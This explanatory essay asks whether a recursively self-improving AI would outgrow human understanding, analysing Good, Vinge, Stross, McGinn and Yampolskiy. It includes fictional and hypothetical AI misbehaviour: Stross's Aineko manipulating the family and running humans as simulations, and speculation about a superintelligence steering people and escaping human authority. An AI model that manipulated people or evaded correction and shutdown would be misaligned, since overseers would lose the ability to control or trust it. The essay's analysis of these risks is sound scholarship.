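# Would a recursively self-improving intelligence become incomprehensible to humans? The argument and the idea of a "weakly godlike" superintelligence

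## The claim and its three steps

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Some writers predict that an AI able to improve itself would become a superintelligence, that humans could no longer follow its thinking, and that it would then detach from the people around it. The term "weakly godlike" for such a mind comes from Charles Stross's science fiction.

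Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance across the range of things people do, which excludes a chess program that beats every human but can do nothing else. A machine that did everything people do, far better, would count even if anyone could read its steps. The definition therefore doesn't imply incomprehensibility, and anyone who predicts it has to argue for it.

Recursive self-improvement is harder to define, because writers give different weight to two ideas, autonomy and compounding. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the strict version of autonomy, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. Wen's (2026) survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, focuses on compounding. It describes the goal as turning gains in a system into a stronger capacity to produce further gains, and adds that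 running an optimiser repeatedly does not qualify.

A system can have the first without the second. As The Rio Times reported in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other US universities gave a mid-sized model access to its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. In each session the model could edit some of them, test the result up to 20 times, and then submit the edit or withdraw it. Eight reported sessions produced three submitted edits. The best one raised the model's accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not stack, and the tests were of mathematics, not of skill at editing weights. (The work is a preprint on one model family, and The Rio Times found no independent replication.)

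The opposite case is a laboratory whose engineers use each model to build the next one faster. Gains there lead to further gains, while people direct the process throughout. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is. For such a laboratory, it is the whole company, including its staff, models and computers.

### Good's argument

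I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the idea its classic form in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine." At the time, he held research positions at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

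Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

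This argument is elegant, but it falls short of the "proof" that the technology site Gizmodo called it. Suppose people build a machine, M1, that outdoes every person at machine design. Then M1 can presumably design a machine, M2, that is better than anything a person could have designed. Since M1 is itself a human design, M2 should be better than M1. This step already has a gap, because Good compared his machine with any one man, whereas a whole field of researchers would have built M1. Outdoing the best individual is easier than outdoing the field.

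An explosion needs two more things. M2 has to be better than M1 at designing machines specifically, and the improvement from M2 to M3 must not be much smaller than the one from M1 to M2, or the series will peter out. Good's passage contains no argument for either. Both may well be true, but they depend on how hard machine design gets as machines improve, and we can't establish that by definition.

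Good added that the machine would be our last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings often omit this condition. Gizmodo's quotation breaks off in an ellipsis just before it, and Salvaggio's stops a sentence earlier, at "left far behind".

The omission changes the argument, because the proviso contains two conditions. The machine must be docile, which is a condition on its aims. It must also *tell us* something, which requires that people can understand its instructions and act on them. So Good allowed for a machine far beyond human intelligence that could still explain at least one important thing to humans. Those humans would have difficulty judging its advice about how to control it, because the machine would know more about the subject than they did.

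### Three steps that can fail separately

Good argued for an explosion. He did not argue that its product would be incomprehensible, still less that it would leave people behind in any sense beyond ability. The full prediction needs three steps:

1. **Compounding.** Each improvement makes further improvement easier, by enough to carry the AI far past human ability.
2. **Incomprehensibility.** The resulting mind passes beyond what any human can understand.
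3. **Detachment.** A mind beyond human understanding loses the ties that connect it to people: communication, dependence, shared aims and human authority.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", opens his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's passage. He analyses compounding in terms of returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra ability a system gains by using the ability it has to improve itself.

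A toy calculation shows why the size of the return matters. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later round adds *k* times as much as the round before. After *n* rounds, the total gain is 10 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹).

- If *k* is 0.5, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never reaches 20 however long the process continues.
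- If *k* is exactly 1, every round adds 10 points. Ability grows without limit, but it grows steadily.
- If *k* is 1.1, the tenth round adds about 24 points, the total by then is about 159, and the gains keep getting larger.

In all three cases each machine builds a better one, so all three are recursive self-improvement, but only the last resembles an explosion. The toy model ignores how long each round takes. A process with modest returns and very short rounds could still outpace people for a while before it levelled off.

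The incomprehensibility step can fail even if compounding holds, because the machine at the end of the process might think much as people do, only faster. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called that weak superhumanity, to distinguish it from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different quality. The step can also hold without compounding, because human engineers might build a system that nobody can understand and that never improves itself.

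Detachment is a further claim, separate from incomprehensibility. A machine that nobody understood might still need people for electricity and repairs, answer their questions, share their goals, or shut down when told to. People could also lose control of a machine they understood perfectly well.

Evidence about one step is therefore not evidence about the next. For example, a finding that AI research has sped up is evidence about compounding but not about the other two steps. The probabilities of the steps also multiply. A reader who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together only about a 50% chance.

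### Four things a person may fail to understand

"Beyond human understanding" is ambiguous, because there are at least four things about a machine that a person might or might not understand. For example, suppose a chess engine that plays far better than any human gives up a rook for a bishop in a quiet position, with no threat in sight.

| What there is to understand | In the chess game | Who may grasp it | Who may miss it |
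| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The output: what the system produced | Rook takes bishop | Anyone who knows the rules | Someone who has never seen chess |
| The reasons: what speaks for that output | A dozen moves later the opposing king has nowhere safe to go | A grandmaster, after some analysis | A club player, and on some moves the grandmaster too |
| The inner workings: the computations that produced it | A search through millions of positions, and a neural network that scores them | The engine's programmer, at least for the search | The grandmaster |
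| The aims: what the system is working towards | Winning the game | A beginner | An onlooker who does not know the engine's settings |

Someone can understand how the engine works without understanding why its moves are good, and vice versa. The programmer can explain the search line by line but may play too poorly to see the point of the sacrifice, while the grandmaster can explain the move and may never have written any code. The beginner can do neither, but can still confidently bet on the engine, because knowing that a very strong player is trying to win is enough to forecast the result.

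An observer can also understand a system's actions without knowing its aim. If a father sets the chess engine to put up a good fight and then lose to his daughter, a strong player watching the game can read every move and see the merit in most of them, but will still think the engine is trying to win until late in the game.

The grandmaster's explanation tells us why the sacrifice is a good move, but not necessarily why the engine chose it. The engine computed scores and may contain nothing that corresponds to the grandmaster's idea of an exposed king. When people explain their own choices, they mostly give the considerations they acted on, or believe they acted on, but a persuasive explanation of a machine's output may be a poor guide to its cause.

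Chess is also an easy example in one respect, because the output is a single move whose meaning the rules fix in advance. A superintelligence might instead produce a proof thousands of pages long, or a design for a device unlike any known one, and people could then fail at the first row of the table.

Distinguishing the four kinds of incomprehensibility makes it easier to see how the argument can go wrong between incomprehensibility and detachment. Nobody today can give a complete account of the computations inside a large neural network. If incomprehensibility means only that, the step is already true, but very little follows from it, because people still direct these systems. Detachment becomes much more plausible if people cannot tell what a machine is proposing or trying to bring about, since they would need to know this to refuse or correct it. The mistake is to show that people cannot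 understand a machine's inner workings and then assume, without making the more difficult case, that they cannot understand its aims either.

### Where AI stands, and three positions

As of late November 2026, AI systems do a growing share of AI research under human direction, but nobody has publicly shown a closed loop in which a system builds better successors without people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is the most detailed outside look at one developer. It attributes most of a recent doubling in the pace of progress to AI assistance, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Indian Express noted that human researchers remain in control of the work. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an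 Anthropic co-founder summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Later in November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to meet its "High" threshold for self-improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) explains that this threshold concerns the ability to contribute to improving AI systems, which is much less than running the whole process. Wen found that systems in existing studies can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that the studies do not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

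None of this settles whether people could understand the resulting mind, and writers take three positions on that question. Some hold that it would be beyond human understanding, because a mind of a different quality would use ideas that people could not learn, however patiently it explained them. Others hold that people could understand it in principle, because a mind that can follow explanations at all can follow any explanation, given enough time and memory. Still others hold that people could predict it well enough without understanding it, as a chess beginner can predict who will win but not the next move.

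## What "weakly godlike" means

"Weakly godlike" describes a mind whose powers look divine to humans but stay within the limits of physics and computation. Readers usually trace the phrase to Charles Stross, a British science fiction writer, though it is unconfirmed where it first appeared or whether anyone used it before him. *Survivor* (2005), the last chapter of his novel *Accelerando*, calls a superintelligence in the shape of a cat "an alien god" and "a small deity wearing a fur coat", but does not use the phrase. His 2003 novel *Singularity Sky* uses a similar one when an engineer lists "weakly superhuman AI" among the technologies that overwhelm a colony. There, "weakly" describes how far a machine exceeds people, much as in Vinge's weak superhumanity, whereas in "weakly godlike" it describes how far a machine falls short of a god.

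### The Eschaton

The Eschaton, the superintelligence in *Singularity Sky*, arises on a future Earth once computers can send information into their own past. The science fiction magazine Strange Horizons noted in its review that this happens too quickly for humanity to notice until the Eschaton acts. One day 90% of the population vanishes, sent by the Eschaton through wormholes to colonies scattered across 6,000 light-years. Beside each colony it has left a monument with a message that begins "I am the Eschaton; I am not your God." In the message, the Eschaton also forbids anyone to violate causality (to send things or signals back in time) anywhere that could affect its own history. Civilisations that try it seem to suffer exploding stars or asteroid impacts.

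People in the novel don't know how the Eschaton works, but its order is clear, and they can guess at least one of its aims, because anyone with a time machine could undo the history that produced it. Of the four things a person might fail to understand, they understand the output and part of the aims, but not the inner workings.

The Eschaton is also not fully detached from humanity. It leaves the colonies machines that can make almost any object and, using the name Herman, secretly employs a human engineer to sabotage a fleet that might be planning to travel back in time. Its need for a human agent makes it less than a god. However, the Eschaton owes its existence to time travel, which may well be impossible, so it is a poor model of what a mind bound by real physics could do.

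### Shells around the sun, and a cat

Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) began as nine stories in *Asimov's SF Magazine*. They follow the Macx family while machines take the solar system apart and rebuild it as "computronium". The website Fourmilab defines this as matter engineered to do the most computation its mass and available energy allow. The computronium surrounds the sun in shells nested like a Russian doll, which Stross calls a Matrioshka brain.

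He describes these minds as incomprehensible both in how much they compute and in the quality of their thought. In the fifth chapter, an outsider can exchange data with the shells, but so much computation happens inside them that no observer could take in more than a small fraction of it. In the same chapter, the minds' thoughts are as far beyond human imagination as a microprocessor is beyond a nematode worm, and *Survivor* compares the minds to an intercontinental missile encountered by an amoeba.

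These are different claims. A billion ordinary people talking at once would also overwhelm an observer, who could still understand any one of them. The worm would not understand the microprocessor even with a million years and a patient teacher. Stross supports the first claim with an argument about bandwidth, but supports the second only with vivid comparisons, which are not evidence that minds differ in this way.

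Detachment in *Accelerando* is largely economic. The surviving humans live in habitats around brown dwarfs, bodies too small to burn as stars, and are rich by any earlier standard. But they take no part in the posthuman economy and can barely understand it. Manfred Macx, the family's founder, thinks his descendants can no more get ahead there than an early hominid could have found work as a rocket scientist. The posthuman minds are still mortal. Many Matrioshka brains burned out when their civilisations suffered "informational collapse".

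Aineko, the family's cat, is incomprehensible in nearly the opposite way. The Macxes understand its plain, sarcastic English, but they can't tell what it wants or whether it engineered their marriages and divorces. It started as a robot toy and grew more intelligent with each upgrade. It claims to have a complete model of human consciousness and to stay one step ahead of Manfred's grandson Sirhan.

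Aineko can simulate people in detail, but it still needs a person to help it decide whether to trust a message it has received. The message, supposedly from another copy of Manfred far away, offers a route to the "deep thinkers" at the edge of the observable universe. "I'm not omniscient," Aineko tells the family. It plans to run a fresh copy of Manfred in a sealed program with the message, let the copy judge, and destroy the program after it outputs one bit, yes or no. Aineko won't use its own model of Manfred because that model contains a great deal of information about Aineko, which a hostile message could extract.

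### Stross's own reading

At the end of *Survivor*, Aineko's cat body dies, the cat's influence over the family seems to lift, and Manfred and his former wife Pamela walk off together. Replying to a LessWrong user whose post about the novel had missed this, Stross explained that the ending is not as happy as it appears. Aineko narrates the book, is not benevolent, and takes the form of a cat because it has worked out that people are easier to manipulate when dealing with a pet. The human "survivors" of the last chapter are simulations that it runs for its own reasons.

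Stross also objects to reading the book as hopeful. He wrote on the technology forum Hacker News, as cstross, that nobody should call it techno-optimistic or pro-AI, since by the end "our entire species is extinct" except as simulations or memories.

He also did not mean it as a forecast. On LessWrong he called himself "something of a skeptic" and described current AI as a hype bubble that he was "pretty certain" would burst within months. He thinks believers in a coming singularity have rebuilt Christianity without its god, so his use of "godlike" is partly satirical, which is often lost when other people use the word. In 2011 he published an essay titled "Three Arguments Against the Singularity", and the novel he is now writing supposes that there is no singularity at all.

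His scepticism is not strong evidence either way. Another commenter pointed out that the internet came to dominate the market after the dotcom crash, so a crash in AI investment would not show what AI can eventually do. But Stross made the scenario in *Accelerando* vivid without claiming it was likely, so it would be a mistake to cite the novel as an expert's prediction that superintelligence will leave people behind.

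### Light, energy and hard problems

What the word "weakly" adds is a claim about limits, and some of those limits can be put into numbers.

One limit on such an intelligence is the speed of light. A shell of computers at the Earth's distance from the sun would be about 17 light-minutes across. If the minds in it ran a million times faster than a human brain, a signal crossing it would take what felt to them like 32 years. A mind of that size could think as one only if it thought slowly. At full speed, it would be more like a civilisation whose members wait decades for messages from the far side.

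In *Accelerando*, this delay keeps advanced civilisations close to their stars, where communication is quick. Readers on LessWrong doubted that every civilisation would stay, because a few pioneers would be enough to send out a self-copying probe. The speed of light limits how closely distant parts of a mind can work together, but it does not stop the mind from spreading.

Energy sets another limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Stross gives his half-built shells a capacity of 10⁴² MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10⁴⁸ instructions per second. The sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so even if the shells caught all of it, they would have only about 4 × 10⁻²² joules for each instruction, roughly a seventh of the energy needed to erase one bit. The fictional machine would therefore not have enough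 energy unless it ran at about −230 °C or colder, or used "reversible" computing, which avoids erasing information. But a machine that stayed within the limit at room temperature could still erase about 10⁴⁷ bits every second, so the limit is too high to help people keep up.

The third limit is computational hardness. Suppose you want to know whether some of the weights in a pile add up to exactly one tonne. The obvious method is to try every combination, but each extra weight doubles the number of combinations. A computer a trillion times faster could handle only 40 more weights in the same time, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. Cleverer methods exist, but most computer scientists believe that no method is fast on every problem of this kind, though nobody has proved it. For some other questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, no ordinary program can give the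 right answer in every case. Aineko hints to Sirhan that it may use a "Turing Oracle", an imaginary device that answers such questions. If it does, it is no longer weakly godlike, because nobody knows of any physical process that could do this.

Computational hardness constrains a superintelligence less than it might seem to, because hardness results are mostly about the worst case or about getting the exact answer every time. A haulier trying to load a lorry to its 1,000-kilogram limit, for example, can stop at 999.

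### Chaos and the pinball table

Chaos limits prediction in particular, because small uncertainties about a chaotic system's present state grow exponentially. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence's abilities would be practically unbounded. They give the example of weather, where detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse after about ten days than a guess based on the local climate record.

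The pinball calculation comes from a companion piece, Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). Three disks sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each with radius *R* = 2 cm and with gaps of *L* = 5 cm between them. A ball bounces among them without friction on a flat board. The calculation compares two parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart.

1. The two paths strike the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. If the angle between those directions is *a*, then *a* is at least *d*/*R*.
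2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the bounce doubles the difference. The paths now diverge by an angle of 2*a*.
3. The ball travels at least *L* before it hits another disk. By then the paths are at least 2*aL* apart, which is at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d*.

With these measurements 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. Suppose somebody knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if two paths start an atom's width apart, one could hit a disk in the centre while the other misses it.

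A less capable observer who knew the starting position to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of the ball after four bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely would let the observer follow it for eight more. More intelligence doesn't help, because the geometry is easy and the prediction is limited by the precision of the measurement.

Heninger is less convincing on why the precision has to stop at the width of an atom. He cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which pinning down an object's position makes its velocity less certain. But this effect is minute for anything as heavy as a pinball. By a rough calculation, if the principle were the only limit, somebody could fix the position of an 80-gram steel ball to about 10⁻¹⁷ metres and forecast about 22 bounces. Atomic precision is still a sensible practical limit, because heat keeps the atoms in the ball and the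 disks jittering. With either limit, the forecast fails within seconds of play.

AI Impacts, the research group that hosts this work, notes that the statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when its exact path is not. For example, a forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next year may still know how much rain to expect over the year.

### Steering instead of predicting

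Heninger describes how good pinball players score without forecasting 12 bounces. They catch the ball on a flipper, shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat this, keeping the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Heninger thinks this supports his view that skill has a ceiling wherever there is chaos, while his critics think it refutes that view. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that intelligence consists in pushing the world towards intended outcomes, which an agent can often do without knowing what would have happened otherwise. In the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reviewer quoted the pseudonymous essayist Gwern's claim that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

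A reply in the same discussion explains why control can be much easier than prediction. Speed, accuracy of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another, so a controller that reacts fast enough can manage with poor forecasts and weak interventions. For example, the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast control systems hold it in place by correcting small deviations before they grow.

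The same point follows from Heninger's own numbers. If a magnet under the table corrected the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, the error would typically grow fivefold, to about half a millimetre, before the next correction reduced it again. The error would not build up, even over a thousand bounces. The 12-bounce limit applies only when nobody corrects the ball's path after launch.

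Steering also has limits, which other commenters raised. The controller needs continuing access to the system, because errors start to multiply again once it loses contact. A superintelligence that wanted to control people this way would therefore have to keep interacting with them. Opponents could also use fast feedback of their own to correct its interference, or base their choices on random numbers it cannot predict.

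Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the human brain might make people harder to manipulate, since a manipulator does better when it can predict their responses. That may be true of plans that depend on somebody's exact words next month, but chaos gives little protection against a manipulator in the room. Ordinary con artists manipulate people without any theory of the brain. Aineko also steers people, provoking Sirhan's anger early so that he won't lose his temper at a more delicate moment.

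*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* raises a broader objection to the argument that chaos would prevent a superintelligence from being much more capable than people. It argues that the same reasoning would apply to humans, who live among the same chaotic systems. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, but they can build roofs to protect themselves from it. Chaos does rule out a mind that foresees everything, but a mind could be far more capable than ours without doing so.

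### Two different ceilings

These limits of physics and computation apply to any mind, and they all lie far beyond what a person can take in and follow. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words. No law of physics prevents a machine from writing a billion words a second, and such a machine would pass that total in about ten seconds.

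A weakly godlike mind is by definition not magic, but people might still be unable to follow it, so replying that a superintelligence "wouldn't be magic" doesn't answer the incomprehensibility argument. Enormous powers alone don't make a mind incomprehensible either. If the fast-writing machine produced a good summary, a person might understand everything that mattered by reading only that. Whether even the best summary would lose some ideas depends on how minds can differ, which the limits of physics don't determine.

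## The case that such a mind would be beyond human understanding

Vernor Vinge's argument for incomprehensibility depends on strong superhumanity, which is a difference in the quality of a mind. Weak superhumanity is only a difference in speed. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) admitted that it is hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. He asked instead whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

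### What speed alone does

The weakly superhuman mind in Vinge's example thinks a million times faster than the people trying to keep it locked up. At that speed, ten years of thought take about five minutes, and the dog's thousand years would take less than nine hours.

Nobody could follow such a mind while it worked. But its thoughts would be human thoughts, and learning a result usually takes much less time than discovering it. This mind would do three centuries of physics in under three hours. A student can learn the main results of those centuries in perhaps four years, because textbooks leave out the dead ends. At that rate, the student would need about 36 years to learn what the mind worked out in one day. People therefore could not keep up with all of its work, but they could still understand any part they chose to study.

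### A difference in kind

Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence assume the weak sort, and that thinking about the strong sort would lead to better guesses. He suggested that strongly superhuman minds could communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. He ended with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it is "beyond the scale of our comprehension". For Dyson, a mind is godlike because people can't understand it, whereas "weakly godlike" describes a mind's powers.

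Vinge describes these strange features in ordinary English that a reader can follow. A mind that can merge with its own copies might still reach conclusions that it could explain to someone who can't merge. The argument therefore depends mostly on the comparison with a dog.

The dog comparison concerns what a mind can discover on its own, but whether something is incomprehensible depends on whether it can be taught. Most people would not invent calculus in a thousand years, but many learn it at school. Nobody can teach a dog calculus either, so the comparison still has some force. But it applies to humans only if humans would be to a superintelligence what dogs are to humans, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

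Vinge joined Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) in a debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. He summarized his position in two claims, that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought the most conservative version of copying human brains onto faster computers would produce only weak superhumanity, because the copies "would not become much greater within themselves". For the larger change, he compared the gap to the one between a human and a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish :-)". Vinge thought the human mind was naturally flexible enough to cope with past technology, which also looked baffling from a distance, but very likely not with this change.

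Robin Hanson, an economist who had organised much of the debate, had expected a specific analysis and was disappointed. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes will come when superhumans do. That is a bit harsh, since the second claim is about what the changes would be like, though Vinge supported it only with analogies.

Another contributor, Damien Sullivan, had heard people say that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He thought companies were already superintelligences of a sort, able to make things too big for one mind to grasp. If so, progress can become less understandable without any new kind of mind. However, presumably somebody understands each part of a 747, and those people can talk to each other. If "qualitatively less understandable" is to mean something new, it must mean that there would be some parts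 nobody understood.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave a more exact account of how this could happen in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). He defined a type of mind as "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. For example, a monkey can't form the concept of an electron. This doesn't make electrons magical or unreal, and McGinn thinks the same is true of whatever is closed to us.

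McGinn, who was writing about consciousness rather than machines, argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people could never arrive at the concept of it through introspection or brain science. His more general argument applies to any subject. Minds, like bodies, are biological products, and they have particular strengths and blind spots. The human mind must form its concepts in some particular way, with no guarantee that this way is good enough for every problem. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who held a similar view, distinguished in the London Review of Books' *Too hard for our kind of mind* between our not being smart enough and our being "smart in the wrong way". Vinge's example of the dog makes a related point, that running a mind faster wouldn't help if it was smart in the wrong way.

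If an AI forms concepts differently from people, it might be able to understand some theories that people cannot.

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, Dennett (1991) thought the monkey was a poor example. The monkey can't understand the answers about electrons, but it can't understand the questions either, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. Dennett therefore asked for an example of a real creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

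McGinn had partly anticipated this. He imagined a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds work. Such a mind could notice that the physical world needs explaining, but could never form the idea of an atom. Dennett's creature is therefore conceivable, but this example is imaginary. McGinn's real example was children, who can appreciate a problem without being able to formulate its solution, "at least for a while". Children grow out of this, so they aren't a case of closure. The historical record isn't encouraging for McGinn either. John Locke thought the true science of matter was forever beyond human reach, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong.

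Dennett also objected that people think with tools. An unaided brain probably can't grasp long division, but people have pencils, blackboards, computers and, above all, language. *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) called the comparison with other animals "pseudo-biological" because it ignores what language does. Language lets each person benefit from everybody else's thinking, which he thought took humans off the scale on which the chimpanzee ranks above the dog. He accepted, though, that some things might in principle defy human understanding forever.

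Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure*, defended McGinn by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure and arguing that Dennett's objection doesn't affect the analogy with animals' non-linguistic closure. This seems right, because if a monkey can't understand some things for reasons other than its lack of language, having language doesn't show that people are free of such limits. But the argument defends only the *possibility* of human closure, which Dennett had already granted.

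Dennett's point about questions is also weaker against superintelligence than it was against McGinn, because it applies only to questions that people can ask. A superintelligence might work on questions that no human could frame. People would then be in the monkey's position and would not even be baffled. This would matter less where the answers affected us, because someone who had no idea what a machine was investigating could still ask whether its plan would poison the river.

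McGinn also relies heavily on how bewildering consciousness is. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that this confuses being unable to produce a true theory of something with having one but being unable to grasp it intuitively. Either can happen without the other. A historian can perfectly grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, which falsely puts the Earth at the centre. Quantum physics may be the reverse case. Physicists use it successfully every day, but Dennett quotes Richard Feynman, who probably grasped it as well as anyone, as saying that nobody understands it.

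If a machine's ideas bewildered us, that wouldn't show that we couldn't understand them. People might have an accurate theory of the machine, and calculate with it, without ever finding it intuitive. That is less understanding than we would like, but more than a monkey has of electrons, since it has no theory of them at all.

### Accurate or readable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to replace the analogies with impossibility results. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he makes two claims about superintelligent systems. The first, unexplainability, is that for some of their decisions, no explanation could be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. If "comprehensible" means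 comprehensible to humans, the two claims are nearly equivalent. He accepts that simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, are fully explainable.

He begins with a dilemma. Suppose a neural network decides mortgage applications using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation of a refusal could list all 100 facts and all the network's weights, but this would be a copy of the network, and nobody would learn anything from it. An explanation that named only the one or two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the others also contributed and the decision might have gone the other way without them.

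Whether that matters depends on the applicant. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system just adds up points and approves anyone who scores above zero.

| | Income | Missed payments | Other 98 facts | Total | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant A | +40 | −55 | +3 | −12 | Refuse |
| Applicant B | +40 | −42 | +3 | +1 | Approve |

"Your missed payments outweighed your income" is a good explanation for A. It leaves out 98 facts, but together they were far from enough to change the result. The same explanation would be wrong for B, who was approved. Someone with access to the system could tell the two cases apart by checking whether the omitted facts were enough to reverse the decision. They could also tell B, briefly and truthfully, that the decision was nearly a tie and many small facts settled it.

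In a real network the facts interact, so how much one matters depends on the others, and good short explanations are harder to find. Yampolskiy is right that simplifying loses something, but under his definition any loss is a failure, and no science meets that standard. An astronomer who explains an eclipse by saying that the moon passed in front of the sun leaves out the mountains along the moon's edge, but we usually still consider the eclipse explained.

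*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) examines what it takes to explain a neural network by the computations inside it. It holds that people always interpret a network at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on what the explanation is for. A rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a system, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a very precise one. This gives a better statement of Yampolskiy's worry, that an explanation could be accurate enough for most purposes and still omit the one detail that makes a system dangerous.

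Yampolskiy also ends up claiming more than he argued for. By his conclusion, "some decisions" has become the claim that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. One of his own examples contradicts this. A chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. That is non-trivial and completely accurate, and a good player can follow it. (He jokes in his acknowledgements that his own subject is "accurately explained and completely comprehensible".)

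### The counting argument

His most mathematical argument borrows a result about data compression. It has three steps:

1. An AI's decision follows entirely from its model and the data it received. Both can go into one long string of 0s and 1s.
2. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole string, but must keep all the information relevant to the decision. Yampolskiy treats this as lossless compression, which is what a zip program does when it shrinks a file that somebody can later restore exactly.
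3. No lossless method can shorten every string. So some decisions have no explanation that is simpler than the system itself.

The third step is a theorem, and we can check it by counting. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each shorter string can stand for at most one of the eight, so at least one of the eight has no shorter string to stand for it.

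The same count proves the much stronger result that no method can shorten even one in 1,000 long strings by 11 bits or more. Eleven bits is less than two letters of ordinary text. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but the number of strings at least 11 bits shorter is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹, which is just under 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024 of 2ⁿ.

The theorem is mostly about random noise, which makes up nearly all strings. Trained networks are not like randomly chosen strings, so the theorem is less damaging than it would be if they were. Zip programs are useful despite the theorem because people rarely want to store noise.

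Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain why a capable network should be compressible. They define structure as compressibility. For example, somebody who knows the equation for an ideal pendulum and how it started can calculate its position at any later moment, so a short description replaces an endless table. A network generalises, meaning it does well on cases it hasn't seen, to the extent that it has learned this kind of structure from its training data. Networks trained on randomised data may memorise it but never learn to generalise. A page of instructions could cover what a network does when it has learned to multiply, but there is no short description of a million random phone numbers that another network has memorised. A superintelligence would have to be very good at handling new situations, so a large part of what it had learned would have to be structure.

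This reply defeats the counting argument, but it doesn't show that people could understand a superintelligence. A compressed description might still be far too long. Shrinking a model with a trillion weights to a hundredth of its size would leave ten billion numbers, which is about the number of words a person could read in 80 years without a break.

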